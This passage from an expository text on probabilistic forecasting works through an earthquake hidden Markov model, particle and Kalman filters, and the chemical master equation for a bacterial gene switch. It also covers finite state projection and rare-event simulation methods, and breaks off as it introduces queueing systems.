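Moving one step forward gives state 1 a probability of 0.996 × 0.955 + 0.004 × 0.050 = 0.951 for 2007. States 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.028 and 0.021. *Forecasting, decoding and state prediction* (Zucchini and MacDonald, 2009) gives the same figures.

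The hidden chain could have followed 3¹⁰⁷ paths, or about 10⁵¹, over the 107 years. The forward algorithm merges paths that reach the same state, so with m hidden states and T observations its work is of order Tm², or about a thousand multiplications here. Normalizing also keeps the numbers large enough for a computer to store. The sum of the products, 0.094 for 2006, is the probability of that year's count given the earlier ones, and these sums multiply to about 10⁻¹⁴³ over the whole record. Without normalization the numbers would shrink to about that size, and a record a little more than twice as long would make them too small to store.

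### Forecasting several years ahead

Let T be the last year with data, h the horizon in years, and x a possible count. The forecast is

Pr(X(T+h) = x | data) = a Gʰ P(x) 1′ / (a 1′)

where

- a is a row of three numbers, and its i-th entry is the joint probability of the whole record and of state i in year T;
- Gʰ is the transition matrix multiplied by itself h times, so its entry (i, j) is the probability of going from state i to state j in h years;
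- P(x) is a 3 × 3 table with the probabilities of a count of x in states 1, 2 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere;
- 1′ is a column of three ones, and multiplying a row by it adds up the row's entries.

The formula applies the definition of conditional probability, Pr(data and x) / Pr(data). The denominator a1′ sums the joint probabilities of the data and each of the three states, which gives the probability of the data. For the numerator, the joint probability of the data, state i in year T, state j in year T+h and the count x is aᵢ × (Gʰ)ᵢⱼ × Pr(x | state j). The matrix product sums this over all i and j.

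Dividing a by a1′ gives the normalized probabilities, (0.996, 0.004, 0.000) in 2006. The forecast is therefore an average of three Poisson distributions, weighted by the probabilities of the hidden states in year T+h. To find the chance of 25 or more major earthquakes in a year, we replace each Pr(x | state) with the Poisson probability of at least 25:

| Hidden state | Chance of 25 or more | State probability, 2007 | State probability, 2016 | Long-run share |
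|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.951 | 0.674 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.142 | 0.028 | 0.220 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.021 | 0.107 | 0.152 |
| Forecast | | 0.024 | 0.122 | 0.184 |

For 2007 the sum is 0.951 × 0.0023 + 0.028 × 0.142 + 0.021 × 0.830 = 0.024. About three quarters of it comes from state 3, although that state has a probability of only 2%. The long-run figure of 18% is close to the observed 21%, since 22 of the 107 years on record had at least 25 earthquakes.

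### Why the forecast settles

The 2007 forecast has a mean of 13.7 earthquakes. The mean rises to 16.4 for 2016, 17.5 for 2026 and 18.0 for 2036, and it approaches the model's long-run mean of 18.3. The eigenvalues of G explain the speed. An eigenvector of G is a row of numbers that multiplication by G only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The long-run distribution, δ, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, because another step leaves it unchanged. The other two eigenvalues are 0.914 and 0.743. If φ is the row of state probabilities in year T, we can write it as δ plus multiples of the other two eigenvectors, v₂ and v₃. After h steps this becomes

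φGʰ = δ + c₂ × 0.914ʰ × v₂ + c₃ × 0.743ʰ × v₃

Only the constants c₂ and c₃ depend on the data. The last two terms both shrink to zero, but the one with the larger eigenvalue shrinks more slowly. After ten years, 0.743ʰ is 0.05 and 0.914ʰ is 0.41. From then on, the distance to the long-run distribution falls by about 59% per decade, or by half every 7.7 years. The textbook's figures follow this pattern, with the probability of state 1 above its long-run share by 0.230 in 2016, 0.094 in 2026 and 0.038 in 2036. For the machine in the first section, the second-largest eigenvalue was 0.4, so its starting condition stopped mattering within days.

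By about 2051 the gap is below 0.01, and the record up to 2006 barely affects the forecast. Further matrix steps reproduce the same distribution, so a program can stop there. More simulation runs would only reduce the sampling error around that distribution.

The speed of settling is uncertain. Zucchini and MacDonald simulated 500 records from the fitted model and refitted the model to each one, a procedure called the parametric bootstrap. The 90% interval for the probability of staying in state 1 runs from 0.750 to 0.988. At the fitted value of 0.955, a quiet spell lasts 22 years on average. The average would be 4 years at the lower end of the interval and 83 years at the upper end. The fitted probability of zero for moving from state 3 to state 1 is also doubtful. If the true probability were below 0.062, we would expect less than one such move in 107 years, so we can't distinguish a small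 probability from zero using this record.

### The particle filter

Simulating the future from the 2006 probabilities is easy: draw a hidden state, move it with G, and draw a count from its Poisson distribution. It is harder to find the 2006 probabilities by simulation, because the simulated past has to agree with the actual counts. The usual Monte Carlo method for this is the particle filter, which follows N simulated hidden states, called particles. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) describes the simplest version, the bootstrap particle filter. For the earthquake model, each year has three steps:

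1. Propagate: move each particle at random, using the row of G for its current state.
2. Weight: give each particle a weight equal to the probability of the year's actual count in its new state, and divide by the sum of the weights.
3. Resample: draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities equal to the weights.

The share of particles in each state then estimates that state's probability, which the forward algorithm computes exactly. To forecast h years ahead, the program propagates the particles h more times without weighting them.

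Resampling is necessary because the particles' weights would otherwise become too unequal. Without it, each particle's weight is the product of its weights in all the years so far. For a count of 11, a particle in state 1 gets about 8 times the weight of one in state 2 and 2,000 times the weight of one in state 3. After ten such years in a row, a particle that stayed in state 1 would have more than a billion times the weight of one that stayed in state 2. Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues (2013), in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, prove that the variance of the weights grows over time. They report that in practice, after a few steps, one normalized weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, so the estimate depends on a single particle however many the program follows.

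Resampling removes particles with low weights and copies those with high weights, so more of the computation goes to histories that fit the data. However, it adds randomness, and if one particle has nearly all the weight, most of the new particles will be copies of it. *Uniform Time Average Consistency of Monte Carlo Particle Filters* (van Handel, 2008) compares the bootstrap filter and a naive Monte Carlo method with an exact calculation. Both converge to the exact answer as the number of particles grows, but only the bootstrap filter does so uniformly in time, so its error doesn't build up as the record gets longer. The proof requires, among other things, that the hidden process eventually forgets its starting point, as the earthquake chain does.

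### Exact and particle filters on a gene network

Imani and Braga-Neto (2017), in *Particle Filters for Partially-Observed Boolean Dynamical Systems*, tested a particle filter against an exact one on a model of the mammalian cell cycle. The model has ten genes, each either on or off, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hidden states. At each step a fixed rule sets the genes, and each gene then flips with a small probability. The filters see only noisy measurements of gene activity. The exact filter is the forward algorithm with 1,024 probabilities instead of three. The particle filter is a refined version that uses the next measurement to choose which particles to keep. Imani and Braga-Neto ran 1,000 simulations of 100 steps for each setting and recorded how often, in percent, each filter estimated the state correctly:

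| Flip probability | Measurement noise | Exact filter | 200 particles | 1,000 particles | 5,000 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Lower | 93.9 | 85.4 | 92.1 | 93.2 |
| 0.01 | Higher | 83.8 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| 0.05 | Lower | 82.9 | 75.0 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| 0.05 | Higher | 58.5 | 50.1 | 55.1 | 56.9 |

Increasing the number of particles from 200 to 1,000 helped much more than increasing it from 1,000 to 5,000. Even with 5,000 particles, almost five for every hidden state, the particle filter was 0.7 to 1.7 points less accurate than the exact filter. The quality of the data mattered more. When flips were frequent and measurements were noisy, even the exact filter was right only 58.5% of the time.

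The particle filter was much faster, which Imani and Braga-Neto give as its main advantage. But their exact filter multiplied by a full 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, which takes about a million multiplications per step. Since the genes flip independently, a program could apply the fixed rule to each state and then process the flips one gene at a time, using about 20,000 multiplications. The comparison therefore overstates the computation needed for an exact answer with ten genes. With 40 genes there would be about a trillion hidden states, and even the faster exact method would be impractical.

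### Where exact updates exist

The forward algorithm works for any finite number of hidden states, as long as the computer can store and update their probabilities. If the hidden state is a continuous quantity, its distribution is a curve, and in general no finite list of numbers describes the curve after every update. The most important exception is the linear-Gaussian system, in which the next state and the current measurement are each a linear function of the current state plus normally distributed noise. If the state's distribution starts normal, it stays normal, so a mean and a variance describe it completely, and the Kalman filter updates both exactly.

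The calculation is short for a single hidden quantity. Suppose the forecast for a ship's position along a channel has mean m and variance V, and an instrument with error variance R measures the position as y. The filter computes K = V/(V + R), moves the mean to m + K(y − m), and reduces the variance to (1 − K)V. If m = 10, V = 4, y = 14 and R = 4, then K is one half, the new mean is 12 and the new variance is 2. If the ship then drifts at random with variance 1 per step, the forecast for the next step has mean 12 and variance 3. With several hidden quantities, V and K become matrices, which are too large to handle for very high-dimensional systems such as the atmosphere.

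Most nonlinear continuous systems have no such filter, but a few do. Papaspiliopoulos and Ruggiero (2013), in *Optimal filtering and the dual process*, identify a class in which the distribution is always a finite mixture of standard curves. The number of curves grows as data arrive, so the computation grows polynomially with the number of observations, whereas the Kalman filter's grows only linearly. One system in the class resembles the earthquake problem. Its observations are also Poisson counts, but the hidden rate varies continuously instead of jumping between three levels.

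Kon Kam King, Pandolfi and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate filtering via discrete dual processes*, used this model to compare approximations with the exact one-step forecast. The forecast from a bootstrap particle filter, whose particles each represent a possible value of the hidden rate, approached the exact curve slowly as the number of particles rose from 50 to 1,500. Their alternative used particles only to choose which curves belong in the mixture and computed the curves exactly. With 50 particles, its forecast was almost indistinguishable from the exact one. The advantage was less consistent when the filters processed whole series of 200 observations. Over 50 simulated datasets, one version of the alternative had smaller errors than the bootstrap filter, and another performed about as well as the bootstrap filter.

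An exact method can also become too slow as the number of hidden quantities grows. *Filtered Markovian Projection* (2025) reports that a direct numerical solution for a gene network with six hidden quantities took 841 seconds, while an approximation that reduced the six quantities to one took 5 seconds.

### Sampling one part and solving the rest

If a model is too large for an exact filter, it may still be possible to filter part of it exactly. A Rao-Blackwellised particle filter splits the hidden state into two parts, r and s. It samples the history of r with particles and, for each particle, computes the distribution of s exactly, using a Kalman filter or the forward algorithm.

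Doucet and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to map a grid of black and white cells while unsure of its own position. A 10 × 10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible maps, far too many for the forward algorithm. But if the robot's path is known, the observations of one cell carry no information about the others, so a separate two-state calculation for each cell is exact. Each particle therefore consists of a possible path and 100 probabilities, one per cell. The method gave good results with 100 particles. On a one-dimensional grid small enough to solve exactly, 50 particles came very close to the exact answer.

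In the ideal case of N independent samples, solving for s exactly cannot increase the variance of an estimate. Let f be the quantity whose average we want, such as a 1 if an event happens and a 0 if it doesn't. Plain sampling draws r and s and records f. The Rao-Blackwellised version draws only r and records E[f | r], the average of f over all values of s given r. Both have the same mean, and the law of total variance connects their variances:

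Var(f) = Var(E[f | r]) + E[Var(f | r)]

The left side is the variance of one plain sample, and the first term on the right is the variance of one Rao-Blackwellised sample. The second term is an average of variances, so it cannot be negative. Doucet and colleagues prove a corresponding result for weighted samples when N is large.

In the earthquake forecast for 2007, the gain from Rao-Blackwellisation depends on the event. Plain simulation draws both the hidden state and the earthquake count, while the Rao-Blackwellised version draws only the state and records the exact Poisson probability of the event in that state. For "exactly 13 earthquakes", which has a probability of 0.105, the variance per sample falls from 0.094 to 0.0004, so about 230 times fewer samples give the same accuracy. For "25 or more", it falls only from 0.023 to 0.0145, a factor of 1.6, because most of the uncertainty about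 that event comes from whether the system is in state 3, and the method still samples the state.

The theorem holds for equal numbers of samples, but each Rao-Blackwellised sample usually takes longer to compute. Fang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced methods for gene network identification and noise decomposition from single-cell data*, compared the method with plain simulation on a chain of reactions among six kinds of molecule. They simulated two of the kinds and solved numerically for the other four. The total error in the joint distribution was 20 times smaller than with plain simulation for equal numbers of samples, and 8 times smaller for equal computing time. For the two simulated kinds alone, plain simulation was more accurate in the same computing time because it could complete more runs.

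## A bacterial gene switch: the probability of a rare event

A cell may contain only a few copies of the molecules that control a gene, so chance can determine what the cell does. Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* can grow Pap pili, hairlike structures that let them attach to a host's cells and cause urinary tract infections. The review *Tiny but Mighty* reports that an analysis of 907 strains identified a version of the Pap genes as a key difference between strains that cause severe infections and strains that cause milder ones. A genetic switch turns the pili on or off in each bacterium. *The finite state projection algorithm* (Munsky and Khammash, 2006) gives the rate of switching from off to on as about one per 10,000 cells per generation. By the required-runs formula, estimating a probability that small to within 1% takes about 100 million simulation runs.

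In their model, a regulatory protein called LRP can attach to the DNA at two sites next to the pili genes. That gives four configurations, and the cell can begin making pili only in configuration 2. A second protein, PapI, slows the release of LRP. With 100 LRP molecules and 5 PapI molecules in the cell, these are the rates of change per second:

| Next configuration | From 1 (no LRP on the DNA) | From 2 (LRP on the upstream site) | From 3 (LRP on the downstream site) | From 4 (LRP on both) |
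|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −200 | 0.625 | 1.033 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | −1.615 | 0 | 1.033 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | −2.023 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −1.658 |

Each negative number on the diagonal is minus the total rate of leaving that configuration.

The four-configuration model leaves out methylation, a chemical marking of the DNA, and the copying of the DNA, both of which affect the real switch. *Diversity in Genetic Regulation of Bacterial Fimbriae* explains that LRP also protects its sites from methylation. According to *Replication-coupled hemimethylation in Escherichia coli K-12*, copying the DNA opens a short window in which the marking enzyme and the regulatory proteins compete for the sites, and the outcome either restores the old setting or replaces it. Munsky and Khammash also solved a fuller model with 64 configurations.

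### The chemical master equation

In the earlier examples, the system changed once per day, contest or year. A chemical reaction can happen at any moment, so the model specifies rates instead of one-step probabilities. If Aᵢⱼ is the rate of moving from state j to state i, the probability of that move during a very short time dt is Aᵢⱼdt. Let wᵢ be the total rate of leaving state i. The system is in state i at time t + dt if it was there already and stayed, or if it was in another state j and moved:

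pᵢ(t+dt) = pᵢ(t)(1 − wᵢdt) + sum over j ≠ i of Aᵢⱼpⱼ(t)dt

Subtracting pᵢ(t) and dividing by dt gives the chemical master equation:

dpᵢ/dt = (sum over j ≠ i of Aᵢⱼpⱼ) − wᵢpᵢ

The equations for all the states combine into dp/dt = Ap, with Aᵢᵢ = −wᵢ. Here p is a column of probabilities, not a row as in the earlier sections, and each column of A adds up to zero because the probability that leaves one state enters another.

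The solution is the continuous-time version of the matrix power Pʰ. Divide the time t into h short steps. Each step multiplies p by approximately I + At/h, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As h grows, the product (I + At/h)ʰ approaches the matrix exponential:

exp(At) = I + At + (At)²/2! + (At)³/3! + …

The predictive distribution is therefore p(t) = exp(At)p(0).

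Adding up this series directly can lose accuracy, because the negative diagonal makes large terms cancel. MATLAB, which Munsky and Khammash used, instead halves At repeatedly until it is small, approximates the exponential of the small matrix, and squares the result once for each halving. For the switch after 10 seconds, the largest entry of At has magnitude 2,000, so eleven halvings bring it below 1. Another method, uniformization, avoids the cancellation and is commonly used for queues, which the next section covers.

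A system that starts in configuration 1 has a probability of 0.002433 of being in that configuration 10 seconds later. We can check this by hand because the system has practically reached its long-run balance by then. In this model, the balance holds separately for each pair of configurations. For configurations 1 and 2, it requires 100p₁ = 0.625p₂, so p₂ = 160p₁. Similarly, p₃ = 96.8p₁ and p₄ = 153.3p₁. The four probabilities add up to 1, so p₁ = 1/411.1 = 0.002433.

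### Simulating one reaction at a time

The standard simulation method for such models is Gillespie's algorithm, which the physicist Daniel Gillespie published in the 1970s. Each round has four steps:

1. Add up the rates of all the reactions that are possible in the current state to get the total rate w.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and set the waiting time to −ln(u)/w.
3. Choose one of the reactions, each with a probability equal to its own rate divided by w.
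4. Carry out the reaction, advance the clock, and repeat until the clock passes the horizon.

The second step works because the probability that nothing happens for a time s is e^(−ws). Setting this probability equal to u and solving for s gives the waiting time. In configuration 1 the total rate is 200, so a draw of 0.37 gives a wait of 0.005 seconds. The next draw picks configuration 2 or 3 with equal probability. If it picks 3, where the total rate is 2.023, a draw of 0.20 gives a wait of 0.80 seconds, after which the system returns to configuration 1 with probability 0.51 or moves to configuration 4. The algorithm samples the master equation exactly, with no time-step error, so the only error is sampling error.

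Munsky and Khammash ran five sets of 10,000 simulations. The estimates for configuration 1 were 0.0029, 0.0025, 0.0027, 0.0027 and 0.0016, which differ from the exact value by −34% to +19%. Errors of this size are normal because only about 24 of every 10,000 runs end in configuration 1, for which the formula from the first section gives a relative standard error of 20%. Four sets of a million runs came within 0.6% of the exact value, which was lucky, since the formula gives a relative standard error of 2% for sets of that size.

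The exact calculation took less than 0.3 seconds, about as long as 10,000 simulation runs, while a million runs took 40 seconds. A run contained about 24 reactions on average, and a longer horizon or faster reactions would increase that number in proportion. The exact calculation would need only one more squaring for each doubling of the horizon. Tau-leaping methods, which approximate the simulation by carrying out many reactions in one jump, can't save time here. Once LRP occupies a site, it must leave before the same binding reaction can happen again, so a jump can safely contain only one reaction.

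### Letting probability leak out

In Munsky and Khammash's second experiment, the number of PapI molecules changes. The cell makes 10 per second while it is in configuration 2, and each molecule breaks down at a rate of 1 per second. A state now consists of the configuration and the PapI count. Since the count has no upper limit, A has infinitely many rows and columns, and a computer can't store it.

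Finite state projection keeps only a finite set of states, J. The matrix A_J contains the rows and columns of A for these states, with their diagonal entries unchanged. A reaction that leads out of J therefore still removes probability from its starting state, but doesn't add it to any other state. The entries of exp(A_J t)p_J(0) then add up to less than 1, and the missing amount, ε, is the leak.

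A simpler case shows how quickly the leak can shrink. Suppose molecules arrive at random, one per second on average, and never disappear. The forecast is for the number present after one second, starting from none:

| Highest count kept | States | Probability retained | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.9197 | 0.0803 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.9963 | 0.0037 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.99992 | 0.00008 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 |

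The user sets a tolerance, such as one in a million, and the algorithm computes the leak for a small set of states. If the leak exceeds the tolerance, the algorithm adds states and recomputes the leak. One way to choose the new states is to add every state the system can reach from the current set with one more reaction.

Two theorems justify this procedure. The first is that adding states to J never lowers the computed probability of any state. The second is that each computed probability is at most the true one and falls short of it by no more than ε. Both follow from the fact that the calculation counts only paths that never leave J. Enlarging J keeps all of these paths and may add more, so no computed probability can fall. The true probability of a state also includes paths that left J and came back, so it is at least as high as the computed one. The true probabilities of all states,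 inside and outside J, add up to 1, and the computed ones add up to 1 − ε, so the shortfalls add up to ε. Since no shortfall is negative, none can be larger than ε, and the same limit applies to the probability of any event.

The algebraic proof depends on the fact that A has negative entries only on its diagonal. Choose a number λ at least as large as the highest rate of leaving any state in J. Then A_J + λI has no negative entries, and

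exp(A_J t) = e^(−λt) × exp((A_J + λI)t)

Every term in the power series of the last factor is zero or positive, and a larger J only adds further terms of this kind to its entries. This proves the first theorem. For the second, let p_out(s) hold the true probabilities of the states outside J at time s, and let R hold the rates of returning from them. The true probabilities inside J are

p_J(t) = exp(A_J t)p_J(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(A_J(t−s)) R p_out(s) ds

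The integral adds up the probability that left J and returned. That probability can't be negative, so the first term, which the program computes, can't exceed the true value.

### Four seconds or eleven hours

Munsky and Khammash started the cell in configuration 1 with five PapI molecules and counted it as switched on if it had at least 20 after 10 seconds. They kept PapI counts from 0 to 30 in each of the four configurations, 124 states in all, and less than a millionth of the probability left those states. The probability that the cell is on lies between 1.376 and 1.383 in 10,000. The calculation took less than 4 seconds.

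They also ran a million simulations with Gillespie's algorithm and recorded the error along the way. The last column gives the relative standard error according to the formula from the first section:

| Runs so far | Time | Error of the estimate | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 18 seconds | 38.8% | 24% |
| 250,000 | 35 seconds | 27.3% | 17% |
| 500,000 | 70 seconds | 9.9% | 12% |
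| 1,000,000 | 140 seconds | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The perfect match in the last row is a coincidence, but all four errors are of the size that the formula predicts. The width of the exact interval is about 0.5% of the probability. For a standard error of 0.5%, the required-runs formula gives

N = 0.99986/(0.000138 × 0.005²) ≈ 290 million

These runs would have taken more than 11 hours on the same computer, at 140 seconds per million. Even then, about one estimate in three would be off by more than 0.5%, while the exact interval is certain to contain the true probability for the given model, apart from rounding.

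### When truncation fails

The example suits exact propagation because only the configuration and one count vary. With L kinds of molecule and M possible counts for each, there are Mᴸ states. Ten kinds with counts from 0 to 30 would give 8 × 10¹⁴ states, and storing one probability for each would take 6.6 petabytes. *Solving the chemical master equation using FiniteStateProjection.jl*, part of SciML's open-source software manual, notes that even with a few kinds of molecule, the truncated equation typically has too many states to solve in full.

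For some models, no finite set of states is large enough. MacNamara, Burrage and Sidje (2007), in *An improved finite state projection algorithm*, give the example of a population that grows from i to i + 1 at the rate i². If it starts at 1, the average waiting times of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to 1.64 seconds, so the population becomes infinite in a finite time. However many states the program keeps, the retained probability stays below 0.70 after one second and below 0.0001 after ten, so the algorithm never stops adding states. Gillespie's algorithm also fails, because it would have to simulate infinitely many reactions. This problem can't occur if the total rate of leaving a state has an upper limit, and real cells contain only finitely many molecules.

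An infinite state space is usually not an obstacle in itself. MacNamara and colleagues numerically solved the Schlögl model, which Gillespie had thought impossible because the model has infinitely many states. The model is a standard test case in which the number of one kind of molecule tends to stay near either of two levels. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, they needed between about 1,000 and 2,800 states, depending on the starting count, and the computation took between 9 seconds and 9 minutes.

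Over a long horizon, the likely states at the end may be far from those at the start. Adaptive methods therefore move the retained set, adding states ahead of the distribution and dropping unlikely ones behind it. *Flux-Preserving Adaptive Finite State Projection for Multiscale Stochastic Reaction Networks* (Dendukuri, Chandrasekaran and Petzold, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. A molecule A turns into B at a rate of one in a million per second, and B then produces C at a rate of 0.1 per second. After 10,000 seconds there is only a 1% chance that A has changed, but if it has, there are about 500 molecules of C on average. The overall mean is therefore about 5.

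They tried the problem on Krylov-FSP-SSA, an earlier adaptive method that Vo and Sidje (2016), in *Improved Krylov-FSP Method for Solving the Chemical Master Equation*, had refined and tested on a signaling network with 22 kinds of molecule. It gave a mean close to zero. Its time steps grew much faster than its retained set, whose states at the end had no more than 12 molecules of C. About 1% of the probability leaked out, which was within the tolerance, so the leak test didn't detect the problem. The probabilities were all correct to within about 1%, but nearly all of the true mean came from the probability that had leaked. The theorems limit the error of a probability, but not the error of the mean of a count with no upper limit.

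Dendukuri and colleagues choose which states to keep partly by their flux, which is the state's probability multiplied by the total rate of leaving it. A state that the system passes through quickly can have a very low probability and still be the only route to the other states. Their method gave a mean of 4.978, against an exact value of 4.983, while the best they could get from the older method was about 4.72. In a model of an oscillating reaction with about 3 × 10¹¹ possible states, their method kept only 50 to 2,000 states at a time.

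These savings weaken the guarantee. The new method's error bound grows at every step by twice the probability that the program is allowed to drop, which was 10% or more per step in the comparisons. After ten steps, such a bound no longer rules out any error, however large. In the oscillating reaction, a range of only 20 values for each of the three counts would give 8,000 states, so a set of 2,000 can hardly describe the tails of the distribution, where rare events are.

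### Seven million states on a laptop

Dendukuri and Petzold (2026), in *A Multigrid Finite State Projection Algorithm*, kept far more states. They placed the Schlögl reactions in four connected compartments, so a state consists of four counts. Because some reactions are much faster than others, their program uses a type of time step that requires solving a large system of linear equations. It speeds this up by merging neighboring compartments, solving the smaller problem, and using the result to correct the large one. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, a forecast with 7.16 million states took about 14 minutes. The calculation was repeated with three limits on the total number of molecules:

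| Limit on molecules | States | Probability retained | Chance of 21 or more molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,929,501 | 0.99329 | 0.44919 |
| 96 | 3,921,225 | 0.99998 | 0.45561 |
| 112 | 7,160,245 | 0.999999995 | 0.45562 |

These results agree well with the theorems, since the first leak was 0.0067 and the answer later rose by 0.0064. But the leak measures only the truncation error. When Dendukuri and Petzold used time steps a quarter as long, the last answer changed to 0.45574, a shift more than 20,000 times that answer's leak.

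They also computed the probability of a rare event, ending with exactly 20 molecules after starting with none. With different reaction rates from before, this probability was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷. A calculation with 487,635 states took 37 seconds and agreed with a finer one to within 0.14%. Sixty million runs of Gillespie's algorithm took 11 minutes, and only four of them ended with 20 molecules, although the expected number was 7.4. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 10% would take about 810 million runs, or two and a half hours.

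### Steering the runs toward the event

All these comparisons use plain simulation, which spends nearly every run on ordinary outcomes. Importance sampling instead simulates a changed model in which the event is common and gives each run a weight to correct for the change. If p(x) is the probability of run x in the real model and q(x) its probability in the changed one, the estimate is

(1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs in which the event occurs

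*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) explains that this estimate is right on average. It is hard to choose q so that the estimate varies little.

The machine from the first section shows how large the gain can be. Plain simulation needs about 524 million runs to estimate its chance of being broken 20 days in a row, 0.1 × 0.5¹⁹, to within 10%. Suppose we simulate a machine that is broken with probability 0.95 every day. It is broken on all 20 days in 0.95²⁰ = 36% of runs, and each of these runs has the weight

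(0.1 × 0.5¹⁹)/0.95²⁰ = 5.3 × 10⁻⁷

Multiplying this weight by the share of successful runs gives the estimate, and 179 runs are enough for a 10% standard error.

This case is unusually easy because only one path leads to the event, so all successful runs have the same weight. Usually many paths lead to the event, and their weights can become as unequal as those in a particle filter without resampling. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, report that the variance of these path weights can grow very large in models of queues in series. They avoid this by using machine learning to estimate weights that depend on the long-run distribution instead of the whole path.

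Splitting leaves the model unchanged and copies runs that get closer to the event. Suppose an event has probability 10⁻¹⁸ and the path to it is divided into 18 stages, each with a 10% chance of success. With n runs per stage, the squared relative error of each estimated chance is 0.9/(0.1n) = 9/n. If the stages are independent, the squared relative error of their product is about 18 × 9/n = 162/n. Reducing the relative error to 10% then takes 16,200 runs per stage, or about 290,000 short runs in total. Plain simulation would need 10²⁰ complete runs for the same accuracy.

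One version of splitting, the weighted ensemble, divides the states into bins and gives each run a weight, with all weights adding up to 1. *Efficient Stochastic Simulation of Chemical Kinetics Networks* (Donovan, Sedgewick and colleagues, 2013) combined it with Gillespie's algorithm. At regular intervals, the program counts the runs in each bin. It copies runs in bins that have too few, dividing each run's weight equally among its copies, and merges the two runs with the lowest weights in bins that have too many. When runs with weights of 0.002 and 0.001 merge, the first survives with probability two thirds and the second with probability one third, and the survivor gets the combined weight of 0.003. Copying and merging keep every probability estimate correct on average.

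Donovan and colleagues could check the method on two models with known exact answers. The first, a cycle of enzyme reactions, has only 404 states:

| Model and event | Exact probability | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme cycle, more than 90 molecules after 100 seconds | 2.72 × 10⁻¹⁸ | (2.47 ± 0.34) × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Schlögl model, at least 700 molecules after 5 seconds | 1.148 × 10⁻⁹ | (1.143 ± 0.047) × 10⁻⁹ |

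The estimate for the enzyme cycle took as much simulation as about 83,000 plain runs. Plain simulation would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ runs to produce the event once, so Donovan and colleagues put the gain at about 10¹². The gain is even larger for the same standard error, which would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ plain runs. But a matrix with 404 rows gives the answer without sampling error, so splitting is more useful for models too large to solve. Donovan and colleagues had no exact solution for a model of two genes that repress each other, in which the average time to switch was about 1.3 million seconds. The weighted ensemble estimated this time more precisely than plain simulation, with about one eight-thousandth of the simulated time. *Rare-Event Sampling of Epigenetic Landscapes and Phenotype Transitions* (2017) applies the method to other gene networks with too many states to list.

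Choosing the bins is the hard part, because they have to follow the route the system takes to the event, and that route may be unknown in advance. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes a related failure in some automatic methods, which measure how close a run is to the event without using the model's timers. These methods don't work when the event is rare because of its timing. Copies of the same run also share a history, so their errors are correlated, and Donovan and colleagues had to repeat the whole procedure several times to measure its accuracy.

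### Networks with too many states to list

The largest model in the study, with 354 kinds of molecule and 3,680 reactions, describes how a receptor on immune cells passes on a signal. With a few hours of computing time, plain simulation could measure probabilities down to about 10⁻³, and the weighted ensemble reached about 10⁻¹⁵. No exact answer exists to confirm the smallest values.

In *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) carry an approximate distribution forward for networks of intermediate size. Their neural network gives the probabilities for the first count, then for the second count given the first, and so on. The product is the probability of the whole state. At each short time step, they retrain the neural network to match the distribution one step later. A signaling network with 16 kinds of molecule and 35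 reactions took 128 hours on one graphics processor. They believe it is the largest biochemical network anyone has studied by solving the master equation, though Vo and Sidje's test network had 22 kinds of molecule.

Weng and colleagues' method has no equivalent of the leak, so they checked it against Gillespie runs. Rare events are also a problem for this method, because the network is trained on states sampled from its own distribution, and these seldom include unlikely ones. To correct this, they drew 15% of the training states uniformly at random in their tests on rare events.

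The hardest of these tests used the Schlögl model in a row of eight compartments, which has 85⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, states. The task was to estimate the probability that all eight compartments end up at the lower level. Weng and colleagues had no exact answer, so they extrapolated a value of 4.75 × 10⁻⁶ from simulations with two and three compartments. At that probability, five million plain simulation runs should produce about 24 such outcomes, which gives a relative standard error of about 20%. An optimized version of Gillespie's algorithm on a single laptop processor reached about the same accuracy as the neural network in a similar time. The neural network also provides the joint distribution of all eight counts, but it had no clear advantage over plain simulation for estimating this one probability.

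## Queueing systems: how cost grows with states and horizon

A modeler can enlarge a queue one place at a time, which makes it easy to measure how much more computation a forecast needs as the model grows. *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* (Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006) compared exact propagation with simulation on two queueing systems, varying both the number of states and the horizon. Probabilistic model checking means using a program to check whether a model meets a requirement about probabilities, such as a limit on the chance of overload.

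The first system has two queues in series, each with room for c messages. Messages arrive at the first queue, move to the second after one service and leave after a second service. The problem is to decide whether the probability that both queues become full within time T, starting empty, is less than 0.5. The rates come from an example published for PRISM, a model-checking program. Messages arrive at a rate of 4c. The first server works in phases that end at a rate of 2, and one message in ten needs a second phase. The second server finishes messages at a rate of 4. A state consists of the two queue lengths and the first server's current phase, so there are (c + 1)(2c + 1) states, or 2,016 for c = 31.

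In the second system, one server visits k stations in a fixed order. Each station holds at most one message, which the server deals with before moving on. The state records where the server is, whether it is polling (checking for a message) or serving, and which stations have a message. For each server position, there are 2ᵏ combinations of full and empty stations when the server is polling, and half as many when it is serving, because the station being served must be full. The total is therefore 1.5 × k × 2ᵏ states, which is 15,360 for 10 stations and about 31 million for 20. The task is to determine whether a server that has just polled station 1, with every station full, has at least a 0.5 probability of polling it again within time T.

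### Uniformization

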